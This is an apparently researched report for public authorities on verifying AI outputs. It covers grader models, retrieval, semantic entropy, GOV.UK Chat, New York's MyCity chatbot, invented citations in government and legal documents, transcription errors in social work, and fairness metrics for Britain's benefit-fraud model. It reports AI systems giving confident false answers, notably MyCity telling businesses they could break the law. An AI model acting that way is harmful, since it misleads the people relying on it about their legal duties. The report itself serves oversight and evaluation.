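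Kalai and colleagues warn that a model used as a grader may mark a confident bluff as correct. Jackson and colleagues compared several grader models with human markers and chose the model that agreed with the humans most often. An authority should run the same comparison on its own questions, because a grader that marks short factual answers well may be poor at noticing a missing exception. Human specialists also miss errors, so two of them should mark part of the sample independently.

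### Retrieval, refusal and repeated answers

Most government assistants include a search step, known as retrieval. For GOV.UK Chat, for example, the Government Digital Service first filters out pages that are old or contain personal information. It splits the rest into sections and keeps their headings, so that a paragraph about self-employed parents is still labelled as applying only to them. When a user asks a question, a search tool finds sections with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs, and ranks current and authoritative ones higher. The model then writes an answer from these sections and cites them.

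Retrieval greatly reduces the need for the model to answer from memory, but it can fail at every step. The search may return the wrong page, or find the general rule and miss an exception two sections below. In the first GOV.UK Chat pilot, some questions went unanswered because the relevant page was too long, according to CX Today's *The UK Government is Experimenting with GenAI Chatbots*. The official page may be wrong. Even with the right passage, the model can misread it or add a plausible detail that isn't in it.

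When an assistant gives a false answer, staff can locate the fault by first checking whether the search gave the model the correct passage. If it did not, the search needs work. If the model had the passage and still answered falsely, the problem lies in the model or its instructions. This check saves a lot of effort, because changing the model cannot fix a search that returns the wrong page.

Refusing to answer is the natural safeguard when retrieval finds nothing useful. GOV.UK Chat can decline, ask a clarifying question or give a partial answer that acknowledges what is missing. Partial answers help people when official guidance covers only part of their question, but readers may mistake part of a rule for the whole rule. Refusal fails as a safeguard when the search returns a page that looks relevant but concerns a different benefit, because the model then has material for a confident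 answer.

Repeated sampling can detect guesses without a reference answer. The software sends the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Comparing the wording alone does not work, because "28 days" and "four weeks" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning before measuring the disagreement.

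Suppose the housing assistant answers the question about the appeal deadline ten times. Grouped by meaning, six answers give one month, three give three months and one gives two weeks, so the proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is the sum of −*p* × ln *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's proportion and ln is the natural logarithm. Here it is about 0.90, and it would be zero if all ten answers agreed. The authority sets a limit above which the assistant declines to answer or passes the question to a member of staff.

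This method would probably have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. It cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, for instance because it learned an old rule or keeps retrieving the same outdated page. Retrieval may cause the method to miss more falsehoods, since identical source passages tend to produce similar answers. The method can also block a correct answer that comes with several wrong ones, and generating ten answers takes much more computing time than generating one. It works best as an extra warning alongside claim checking.

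### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published unusually detailed results for its assistant. The team began with a prototype in July 2023 and tested it internally before inviting members of the public to try it. Specialists assessed both the answers and the pages retrieved, and officials from across government tried to make the system misbehave (Government Digital Service, 2024). In the first test with outside users, in late 2023, nearly 70% found the answers useful. But the answers did not reach the accuracy required for the site, and the team continued testing instead of launching (Government Digital Service, 2024).

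Two larger pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. Reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, and researchers watched 99 people do timed tasks. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope.

Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% in the figures published in March 2026. The government credits both its own changes and better underlying models. Assessors accepted an answer only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question.

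The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to the questions it answered, then out of every 100 people who ask a question within its scope, about 79 receive a fully accurate answer, 9 receive a flawed one and 12 receive none. The published results do not separate minor flaws, such as omitting a useful link, from serious ones, such as omitting an income limit, which could lead people to claim money they must later repay.

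Users' opinions are a poor measure of accuracy, because people usually ask when they do not know the answer and so struggle to judge whether the one they get is right. In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful, only slightly more than in 2023, when its answers were not good enough for release. The 73% also appears to come from just 45 responses.

The government added a "check this answer" feature, which puts links under each answer so that users can compare it with the official pages (Government Digital Service, 2024). Participants appreciated it. However, the links help careful readers most, and someone who turned to the assistant because the official page was hard to understand may not be able to check the answer against that page.

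Improving accuracy also made the assistant slower. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction increased when researchers simulated faster ones. The team is considering showing the beginning of each answer while the model is still writing the rest, which would require redesigning some safety checks.

The Government Digital Service (2026) released the assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Its evaluation is strong evidence that the assistant improved steadily under a demanding standard, although the Service both built and tested it. The Service says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but its account of the pilots gives no figures for those assistants. An outside team could test that claim with the same questions.

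### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. It was part of MyCity, a project to combine the city's digital services, and ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law.

New York City's chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires them to accept it. It could not correctly state the minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also said that landlords did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, such discrimination had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

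The journalists chose their questions to find errors, so their results can't be used to estimate an overall error rate. But these were ordinary questions for a business owner, and the correct answers were on public record, so a modest set of test questions with reference answers would probably have exposed the failures before launch.

City officials had recognised the danger. The Markup (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel discussion about an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. He said that government could not risk losing trust in that way "even one time". A partner at the company that worked on the tool told the same panel that concerns should be worked through but not used to slow the project down.

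*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the city left the chatbot on its official website after the errors became public. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. Staff improved some answers, appeared to restrict the questions it would take and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning contradicted the purpose of the service, because business owners used it to find out what the law required.

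In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. He put its cost at around $500,000, and building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website, almost two years after the first reports of its errors.

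## Checking AI-written documents and case records

Officials also use language models to draft policy papers, reports and case notes. Someone normally approves a report or case note before it takes effect, and can check each important claim in it. With a public assistant, an authority can only estimate how often the answers will be false, because nobody can read them all in advance.

### Four questions for each source

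Suppose a draft housing policy states that "early mediation prevents 40% of evictions" and cites a journal article. A checker should ask four questions:

1. **Does the source exist?** The checker looks for the article on the journal's own website or in a library catalogue. For a court judgment, the place to look is an official or established legal database.
2. **Is it correctly attributed?** The authors, title, journal and year must match, and any quotation must appear in the source word for word.
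3. **Does it support the sentence?** The article might report that 40% of tenants who completed mediation kept their homes. Some of them would have kept their homes anyway, so mediation did not prevent 40% of evictions.
4. **What did the draft leave out?** The article may say that the benefit disappeared after a year, or a larger study may have found no benefit.

The checker needs to find the source itself, because a mention of it elsewhere is weak evidence that it exists. Models invent references for the same reason they invent other facts, and some invented references have already entered academic literature. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* cites a study in *Nature* that found citations a model may have invented in 2.6% of academic papers from 2025, up from 0.3% in 2024. An assistant that confirms a reference may have found it in another document that repeats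 the mistake.

Junior staff can answer the first two questions quickly, and software can do some of the searching. The other two require someone who knows the subject and has time to read. For each source, the checker should record the passage that supports the claim, so that the official who approves the document can read it too. The checker should also check important statements that have no reference in the same way, because otherwise a writer could pass the check by deleting references.

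### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The 86-page document had 67 references. The organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft.

News24 reported the next day that at least six of the references were fictitious. Some named real journals, including *AI & Society* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose editors confirmed they had never published the articles, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement reproduced in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations "were included without proper verification".

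A quick random check could easily have missed the problem. If exactly six of the 67 references were fake, the chance that the first one picked is genuine is 61 in 67. The chance that the next is also genuine is then 60 in 66, and so on. For ten references, the chance of missing all six fakes is:

61/67 × 60/66 × 59/65 × … × 52/58 ≈ 0.36, or 36%

Someone who checked 20 references would still miss all six fakes about 11% of the time, and would need to check 26 to bring that risk below 5%. Even then, finding one fake would not reveal the other five. Confirming that all 67 sources existed would take less than six hours at five minutes each, so the department had little to gain from sampling. News24 found at least six fakes, and The Next Web noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether the remaining references were genuine.

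How the false references got into the draft is less clear. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general said two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. She also said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious ones had also come from Chile, she would not confirm it, because the investigation was still under way. The suspensions were precautionary and not a finding of guilt.

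Committee members doubted that two people alone could be responsible for a failure that had passed through several stages of review. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that he admitted in September that the department had not scrutinised the bibliography.

The department appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the policy's positions, evidence and references, but its own staff will still write the new draft. The department first planned to publish that draft in January 2027. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that it is now not due before March. The false references will therefore have delayed public consultation by at least ten months.

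In a much larger case at another South African department, News24 found that 102 of the 148 references in a Home Affairs white paper on immigration were fake, according to allAfrica. Checking three references at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one fake. The department's initial review suggested that someone had added the references afterwards and that the text did not cite them, according to iAfrica. The department withdrew the reference list, suspended two officials and hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the list was withdrawn, readers still could not see what evidence the policy's claims were based on.

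### The US health department's teen pregnancy policy

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 it published new grant conditions requiring applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later it ended nearly all existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in July.

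The error emerged during the lawsuit. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers on Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), reported that five of the seven articles cited in the new grant notices could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Talmor represented the plaintiffs, but the government offered little defence of the policy's merits at this stage, and anyone with access to the journals can repeat the check.

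The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) accepted that some of the cited studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for. Judge Christopher Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but did not find that HHS had used AI. On 19 August, his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the department from implementing the policy until a final ruling.

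The false citations were a small part of the 61-page opinion. Cooper found that the policy was probably unlawful because its terms were too vague, it ran counter to the evidence before the department, and HHS had not properly explained the change. Some news reports made the false citations sound like the main reason for the ruling. HealthDay (2026), for example, reported that the judge had blocked the changes after ruling that officials backed them with studies that appear not to exist.

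The injunction did not restore the terminated grants that the plaintiffs wanted back, worth tens of millions of dollars according to HealthDay, because Cooper was unsure that his court had the power to do so. The programmes therefore still faced closures and layoffs, even though their lawyers had shown that the department's evidence was poor.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of, which seemed outside her field.

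Rudge found more references to work that did not exist, as well as an invented quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the press. A checker without his knowledge of the field could have found the same errors by looking up each title and comparing the quotation with the judgment. Instead, an expert reader happened to notice something odd after the report was public.

In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in preparing the report. The reference list shrank from 141 sources to 127, but the department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

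Rudge objected to some of the firm's corrections, which replaced a single fake reference with several real ones. He argued that the original claims could not have been based on any particular source, since the firm had apparently looked for evidence after making them.

### Why a new reference does not repair the claim

A false reference often means that nobody had evidence for the claim. A model can write a plausible claim and a plausible citation together without having read anything that supports either. If an official then searches for a real article that agrees with the claim, the new reference will pass a check that it exists, but the search was biased towards agreement.

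Suppose ten sound studies have tested whether mediation prevents evictions, and three found a benefit. An official who wants to keep the draft's claim that mediation works will probably find one of those three and stop looking. The new citation is genuine and may support the claim, but readers will not learn about the seven studies that found no benefit.

In the American case, better citations might not have saved the claim. By law, most of the grant money must go to repeating programmes already proven effective, and seven real articles about body literacy would not have shown that a programme centred on it had worked. HHS itself acknowledged a "near absence" of education standards on body literacy, and the evidence before the court indicated that no existing pregnancy prevention curriculum both centred on it and met the other conditions.

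A claim with a false reference may still be true. An experienced official may have written a true sentence and then asked an assistant to supply a source for it. Staff should set the sentence aside, search for evidence for and against it, and then decide whether to keep, change or delete it. They must also review any recommendation that relied on the claim. If they replace a reference, they should record whether the new source changed their view, because a long list of replacements with no changed conclusions suggests that nobody reconsidered the claims.

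### Courts and police

False sources are more immediately dangerous in legal work, because a single precedent can decide a case. A 2026 High Court judgment (EWHC 2778) concerns a nonexistent precedent that an English prosecutor cited. The US Justice Department has made a finding against two of its own lawyers in a similar matter.

Decision-makers make the same mistake. A South African labour arbitrator relied on a judgment that did not exist when he allowed six former Post Office employees to pursue unfair dismissal claims, according to *South Africa*, Broughton's 2026 report for the news agency GroundUp. The Labour Court ruled that his decision was a "nullity" because the Post Office was under a form of insolvency protection that barred the proceedings. In another South African case, an appeal hearing found at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations in an acting judge's ruling, according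 to Bizcommunity's *Acting judge told to explain possible AI 'hallucinations' in judgment*.

In England, West Midlands Police used a false answer from Microsoft's Copilot in an intelligence report about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report mentioned a match against West Ham that never took place, an error the police could have caught by checking a fixture list. The report was part of the evidence for a decision to bar the club's supporters from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025.

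The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the mistake came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he acknowledged that Copilot had produced it. He retired the same month, after wider criticism of how the force had handled the evidence. His first answer suggests that the force had kept no usable record of where the claim came from. If the force had noted the source beside each item of intelligence, senior officers could have traced the error before giving evidence to Parliament.

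### When AI use is admitted and when it is inferred

Public accounts often describe all these errors as AI hallucinations, but the evidence for this varies:

| Case | Evidence that someone used AI | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's AI policy | Two officials acknowledged using ChatGPT, according to their director-general | Whether ChatGPT or a translated document introduced the false references |
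| Deloitte's report | The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o | How each error arose |
| West Midlands Police | The chief constable acknowledged that Copilot produced the false match | Why nobody checked it |
| US teen pregnancy policy | The judge inferred it from the pattern of false citations | Whether anyone used AI at all |
| South African labour ruling | The judge inferred it from the nonexistent judgment | Whether the arbitrator used AI |

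People also misremember titles, copy faulty references from each other and occasionally invent sources on purpose. A false reference alone therefore does not show who introduced it or how, which matters when an authority disciplines someone. The origin is much less important to the person checking the document, who needs to remove an unsupported claim either way.

Disclosure rules can still help, because a checker who knows which passages a model drafted can examine them more closely. But the rules depend on staff admitting that they used a model. South Africa's director-general concluded that her department needed stronger verification as well as disclosure. An authority should therefore check every reference in an important document, including those in passages that staff say they wrote themselves.

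### Case notes and transcripts

A case note rarely has references, so the checker has to compare it with the recording of the conversation or the original file. In social work, software often records a visit, transcribes the speech and uses a language model to summarize the transcript. Both transcribing and summarizing can introduce errors. A summary that matches its transcript can still be false if the transcript misstates what the person said.

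Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured errors at the first step, transcription. They ran thousands of short audio clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and compared the output with what people had actually said. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% included explicit harms, such as made-up violence or false details about people. Whisper transcribed one speaker's description of a boy with an umbrella as a story about a killing.

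The inventions were more common when recordings contained long pauses. This is a concern for social work because people may pause before describing abuse or grief. If a recorded visit consisted of 200 such clips and 1% contained an invention, the transcript would have two on average. The researchers used recordings made for language research and a 2023 version of Whisper, so the rate for a current tool on a home visit could be quite different.

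Evidence from social work is more direct but does not give an error rate. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used transcription tools. Many said the tools saved time and let them pay more attention to the person in front of them. But one described a summary that indicated a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned suicide. Another said that when a child talked about parents fighting, the transcript referred to things like fish fingers, flies or trees.

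The two mistakes could do opposite kinds of harm. The false note about suicide might lead to an unnecessary and frightening intervention and reappear in the client's later assessments. The garbled account of fighting could hide a child's disclosure of violence at home. Nonsense about fish fingers is easy to notice in a transcript, but a summary might omit it, removing the only clue that something was wrong.

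The most common errors call for different checks:

| Type of error | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The note records suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned | Find the passage in the recording |
| Misheard words | "Fifteen milligrams" becomes "fifty" | Listen again to names, numbers, dates and medicines |
| Wrong speaker | The note attributes a mother's fear to her son | Listen to who is speaking |
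| Lost negative or doubt | "I don't think he hit her" becomes "he hit her" | Compare the exact wording |
| Omission | The note leaves out a recent fall | List the key facts before reading the summary |

Omissions were the larger problem in the London care records described earlier, and they leave no false statement for a reader of the finished note to notice. A social worker can guard against them by writing down the five or six most important points immediately after a visit, before opening the AI draft, and then adding any that the draft left out. A worker who reads the draft first may remember the visit as the draft describes it.

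Listening to every recording in full would use up much of the time the AI saves. A practical compromise is for the worker to replay the passages that support any statement about danger, abuse, self-harm, medication, money or a person's wishes, and to search the transcript for important topics missing from the summary. They should also replay any passage where the transcript makes no sense. Where possible, the person concerned should see the note and have a chance to correct it, though this may be unsafe if an abuser could read it too.

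The authority also needs to keep the recording until the worker has finished checking. Early deletion protects privacy, but it removes the best evidence in a dispute about what someone said. A short, fixed retention period, with an exception for disputed notes, would address both concerns. If the worker finds a serious error after approving a note, other staff may already have copied it into a care plan, a court report or a referral. The worker has to correct the original, trace those copies and tell the people who relied on them.

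Managers can measure how well this works by having a second person compare a random sample of approved notes with their recordings. If 60 notes contain no serious error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for the true rate. For a service that writes 10,000 notes a year, that could mean up to 500 records with serious errors, so a small clean sample is no reason to stop checking individual notes.

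## Measuring whether groups are treated unequally

Checking case notes one at a time can uncover errors, but it cannot show whether they mostly affect women or people born abroad. To find that out, an authority has to sort its results by group and compare error rates. The comparison can mislead if the data are skewed, so the people doing it need to know how bias gets into a system.

### How bias enters

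A risk-scoring model can learn bias from its labels, as the British medical school's admissions program did. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published in December 2025, describes a model trained on the outcomes of past requests for benefit payments. If officials had refused foreign applicants more readily because they found foreign documents hard to check, such a model would learn to treat signs of foreign birth as signs of fraud.

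Uneven checking makes this worse, as with the police patrols described earlier. If two districts each have 1,000 claims, 5% of them fraudulent, and officials check 400 claims in one and 100 in the other, they will find about 20 frauds in the first and 5 in the second. If the developers then label every unchecked claim as honest, the model learns that fraud is four times as common in the first district and sends officials back there. DWP feeds the results of its reviews back into its model, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The department limits the danger by also sending caseworkers a random sample of requests the model rated low risk.

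Unrepresentative data cause errors even when every label is right. Irregular earnings may be a fair warning sign for most claimants, but they are normal for seasonal workers such as fishing crews. If only a few dozen of 50,000 training cases are seasonal workers, the model has very few examples of this exception and applies the majority's pattern to them.

Deleting a trait from the data often fails because the remaining variables can act as proxies for it. An authority can check how well the deletion worked by training a second model to predict the trait from those variables. If it predicts nationality correctly 90% of the time from postcode, bank and length of work history, the fraud model still has nearly the same information as before.

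A system can make accurate predictions and still treat groups unequally if it predicts the wrong thing. The choice of what to predict is easy to overlook because developers often make it before anyone mentions fairness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future medical costs well, but it used those costs as a substitute for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were sicker. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients automatically picked for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

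Benefit agencies face a similar choice. A model that predicts any incorrect payment will flag many people who make honest mistakes, such as carers whose hours change every week, while one that predicts deliberate fraud will flag different people. Agencies must also choose how large an error to count. DWP counts a payment as incorrect in its official statistics if it is wrong by 10p, but looks for larger sums when it reviews existing claims.

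### The four possible results

A flag is either right or wrong, and so is the absence of a flag. Suppose a model scores two groups of 1,000 claimants. In Group A, 30% have committed fraud, and in Group B, 20% have. The model finds 60% of the fraud in each group, and 60% of its flags are right in each. Every claimant then falls into one of four cells:

| | Committed fraud | Did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
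| **Flagged** | A: 180, B: 120 | A: 120, B: 80 |
| **Not flagged** | A: 120, B: 80 | A: 580, B: 720 |

All the common measures of unequal treatment come from these eight numbers. They differ mainly in what they divide by:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 30% | 20% |
| Share of fraud found | Rightly flagged ÷ everyone who committed fraud | 60% | 60% |
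| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did nothing wrong | 17.1% | 10% |
| Share wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 12% | 8% |
| Precision | Rightly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 60% | 60% |

An investigator could reasonably call the model fair, because a flagged file is equally likely to reveal fraud in either group. But an honest person in Group A could reasonably object, because it is also true that she is 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as an honest person in Group B.

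The flag rate is the easiest to measure because it requires no investigations. Precision requires the results for flagged cases, which an agency collects anyway. The false positive rate is harder to measure because it depends on how many people in the group are honest, including those the model never flagged and nobody checked. The agency has to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate that number.

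A modest sample of unflagged claimants may be enough to estimate the false positive rate. Group A has 700 unflagged claimants, and 120 of them (about 17%) have committed fraud. If officials check 200 of the 700 at random, they will find about 34 frauds, and the usual margin of error puts the true share between roughly 12% and 22%. The false positive rate is then between about 16% and 18%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The share of all fraud that was flagged is much less certain, between 54% and 68%.

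### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The gap in false positive rates between the two groups follows from arithmetic. Call the true rate of fraud in a group *p*, the share of fraud found *s* and the precision *v*. Among *N* people, the model rightly flags *s* × *p* × *N*. These are a fraction *v* of all its flags, so for every right flag there are (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of honest people, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives:

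false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

For Group A this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 17.1%. For Group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 10%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the true rates of fraud.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's developer replied that its precision was similar for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants in the data. Chouldechova showed that if the true rates differ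 between groups, a model that sometimes flags people wrongly cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and an equal share of true cases found in each group.

An agency that insists on equal false positive rates therefore has to accept a difference somewhere else. Suppose it wants a false positive rate of 10% in both groups while keeping precision at 60%. It could then wrongly flag only 70 people in Group A, so at 60% precision it would correctly flag 105. It would find 35% of the fraud in Group A and 60% in Group B.

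Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- A score means the same thing in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are true cases whichever group they belong to. This is called calibration.
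- True cases have the same average score in each group.
- Honest people have the same average score in each group.

To prove this, suppose the scores are calibrated, so the average score in each group equals the group's true rate, *p*. Let *h* be the average score of honest people in the group and *f* the average score of true cases. Then (1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × *f* = *p*, which rearranges to *h*/(1 − *f*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *h* and *f* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect model, which scores every true case 1 and every honest person 0.

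These theorems do not show that the gap in any particular system is unavoidable, though people sometimes cite them to suggest that nothing can be done about unequal systems. The identity helps to check whether a gap is unavoidable. If an audit of Group A found a false positive rate of 25% instead of 17.1%, the different rates of fraud could not explain the excess. The model would have to be less precise for Group A or be finding a larger share of its fraud, and the agency could look for the reason.

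The theorems also do not prevent an agency from reducing the harm to both groups. If precision rose to 90% in each group and the model still found 60% of the fraud, the false positive rate would fall to 2.9% in Group A and 1.7% in Group B. Honest people in Group A would still be 1.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap would shrink from seven percentage points to about one.

The measure to prioritise depends on what a flag does to people. When a flag stops someone's money, the false positive rate and the share wrongly flagged matter most. When it brings help, such as an extra visit from a nurse, the people the model missed have the stronger complaint. Choosing the measure is a policy judgement, which an agency should make openly and before it sees the results.

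These fairness measures all assume that the labels are correct, which is their most serious limit. Suppose 100 of the 300 people in Group A whom officials recorded as committing fraud had made honest mistakes. If the model flagged them at the same rate as real fraudsters, only 120 of its 300 flags in Group A were right. True precision is then 40%, and the false positive rate is 180 out of 800, or 22.5%. The agency's table would still show 60% precision and a 17.1% false positive rate. It would also show more fraud in Group A, although the real rate is 20% in both groups.

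### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model to score requests for fraud risk. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, and payment is held during the review. The caseworker does not see the score or know whether the model made the referral. Withholding this information is good for both claimants and measurement, because caseworkers who saw a high score might be more inclined to find fraud, which would make the model appear correct.

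DWP published its first detailed fairness results in July 2025. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment with a statistical annex, covers requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone made several requests, the analysts picked one at random so that frequent applicants would not distort the figures.

The analysis used two measures. "Risking disparity" compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups, and "outcome disparity" compares precision, the share of flagged requests for which a caseworker then refused the advance. Each measure is expressed as a relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by the rate for the largest group. For example, the published relative likelihood of being flagged is 1.67 for people aged 16 to 24 compared with those aged 35 to 44. The model would produce that ratio if it flagged 4% of requests from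 the younger group and 2.4% from the older group. These percentages are invented because the annex gives only ratios.

DWP called a disparity "notable" if the ratio fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. This is the four-fifths rule, which comes from American guidance on hiring. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so swapping the two groups does not change the result. The analysts also tested whether each difference could be due to chance. With more than a million requests, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so it makes sense to look at size as well.

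| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
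| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The model's clearest fault is that it probably overstates the risk posed by older claimants. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were little more than half as likely to be right. More fraud among older claimants could explain the higher flag rate, but it would not normally make the flags so much less accurate. The figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over is striking but less reliable, because they made up only 0.1% of the data. Most people that age cannot claim Universal Credit, and those who can have usually qualified through a younger partner or moved from an older benefit. With so few examples, the model may well treat their unusual circumstances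 as suspicious.

The nationality figures are harder to interpret. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and the flags were about equally likely to be right for both groups. In the worked example, the model also flags Group A 1.5 times as often as Group B with equal precision, because fraud is more common in Group A. The ratios don't show whether there is a similar real difference between nationalities or whether caseworkers refuse foreign applicants more readily, perhaps because these applicants have trouble producing documents quickly. Readier refusals could produce the same figures because every refusal counts as a correct flag.

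DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. For example, a criminal gang may submit requests in the names of foreign nationals, so more fraud among such requests does not mean that foreign nationals commit more fraud. This is a fair point, but it does not help a genuine applicant whose request resembles the gang's.

Whatever the explanation, honest applicants in this group bear a heavier burden. The share of a group wrongly flagged is its flag rate multiplied by (1 − precision). If the flag rate for non-UK nationals is 2.27 times as high and precision is the same or slightly lower, the share of them mistakenly referred is at least 2.27 times as large. For people aged 55 to 65, it is at least 2.8 times as large.

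The department's test for a good result is also weak because it considers the direction of a disparity but not its size. A disparity passes if both ratios are on the same side of 1, since the department reasons that a group with less fraud should be flagged less often. The results for couples passed because both ratios were below 1, even though the model flagged couples only 17% less often than single claimants and those flags were 76% less likely to be right. The results for people aged 45 to 54 failed, although precision for that group was only 14% lower.

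The annex does not report precision, but other published figures suggest a rough ceiling. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid, or 7.5%. It found fraud 2.9 times as often among flagged requests as in a random sample. If that sample is representative, and fraud makes up about the same share of advances by number as by value, precision was no higher than about 22%. The £60 million excludes fraud that DWP stopped before payment, so the ceiling could be somewhat higher. Even so, most of the people the model flagged were probably entitled to their advance.

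### The traits that DWP could not test

British equality law lists nine protected characteristics, but DWP tested only age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It had too little data on the other eight: sex, race, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Nationality, living as a couple and reporting an illness are related to some of these, but the department warned against treating them as equivalent. For instance, an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability.

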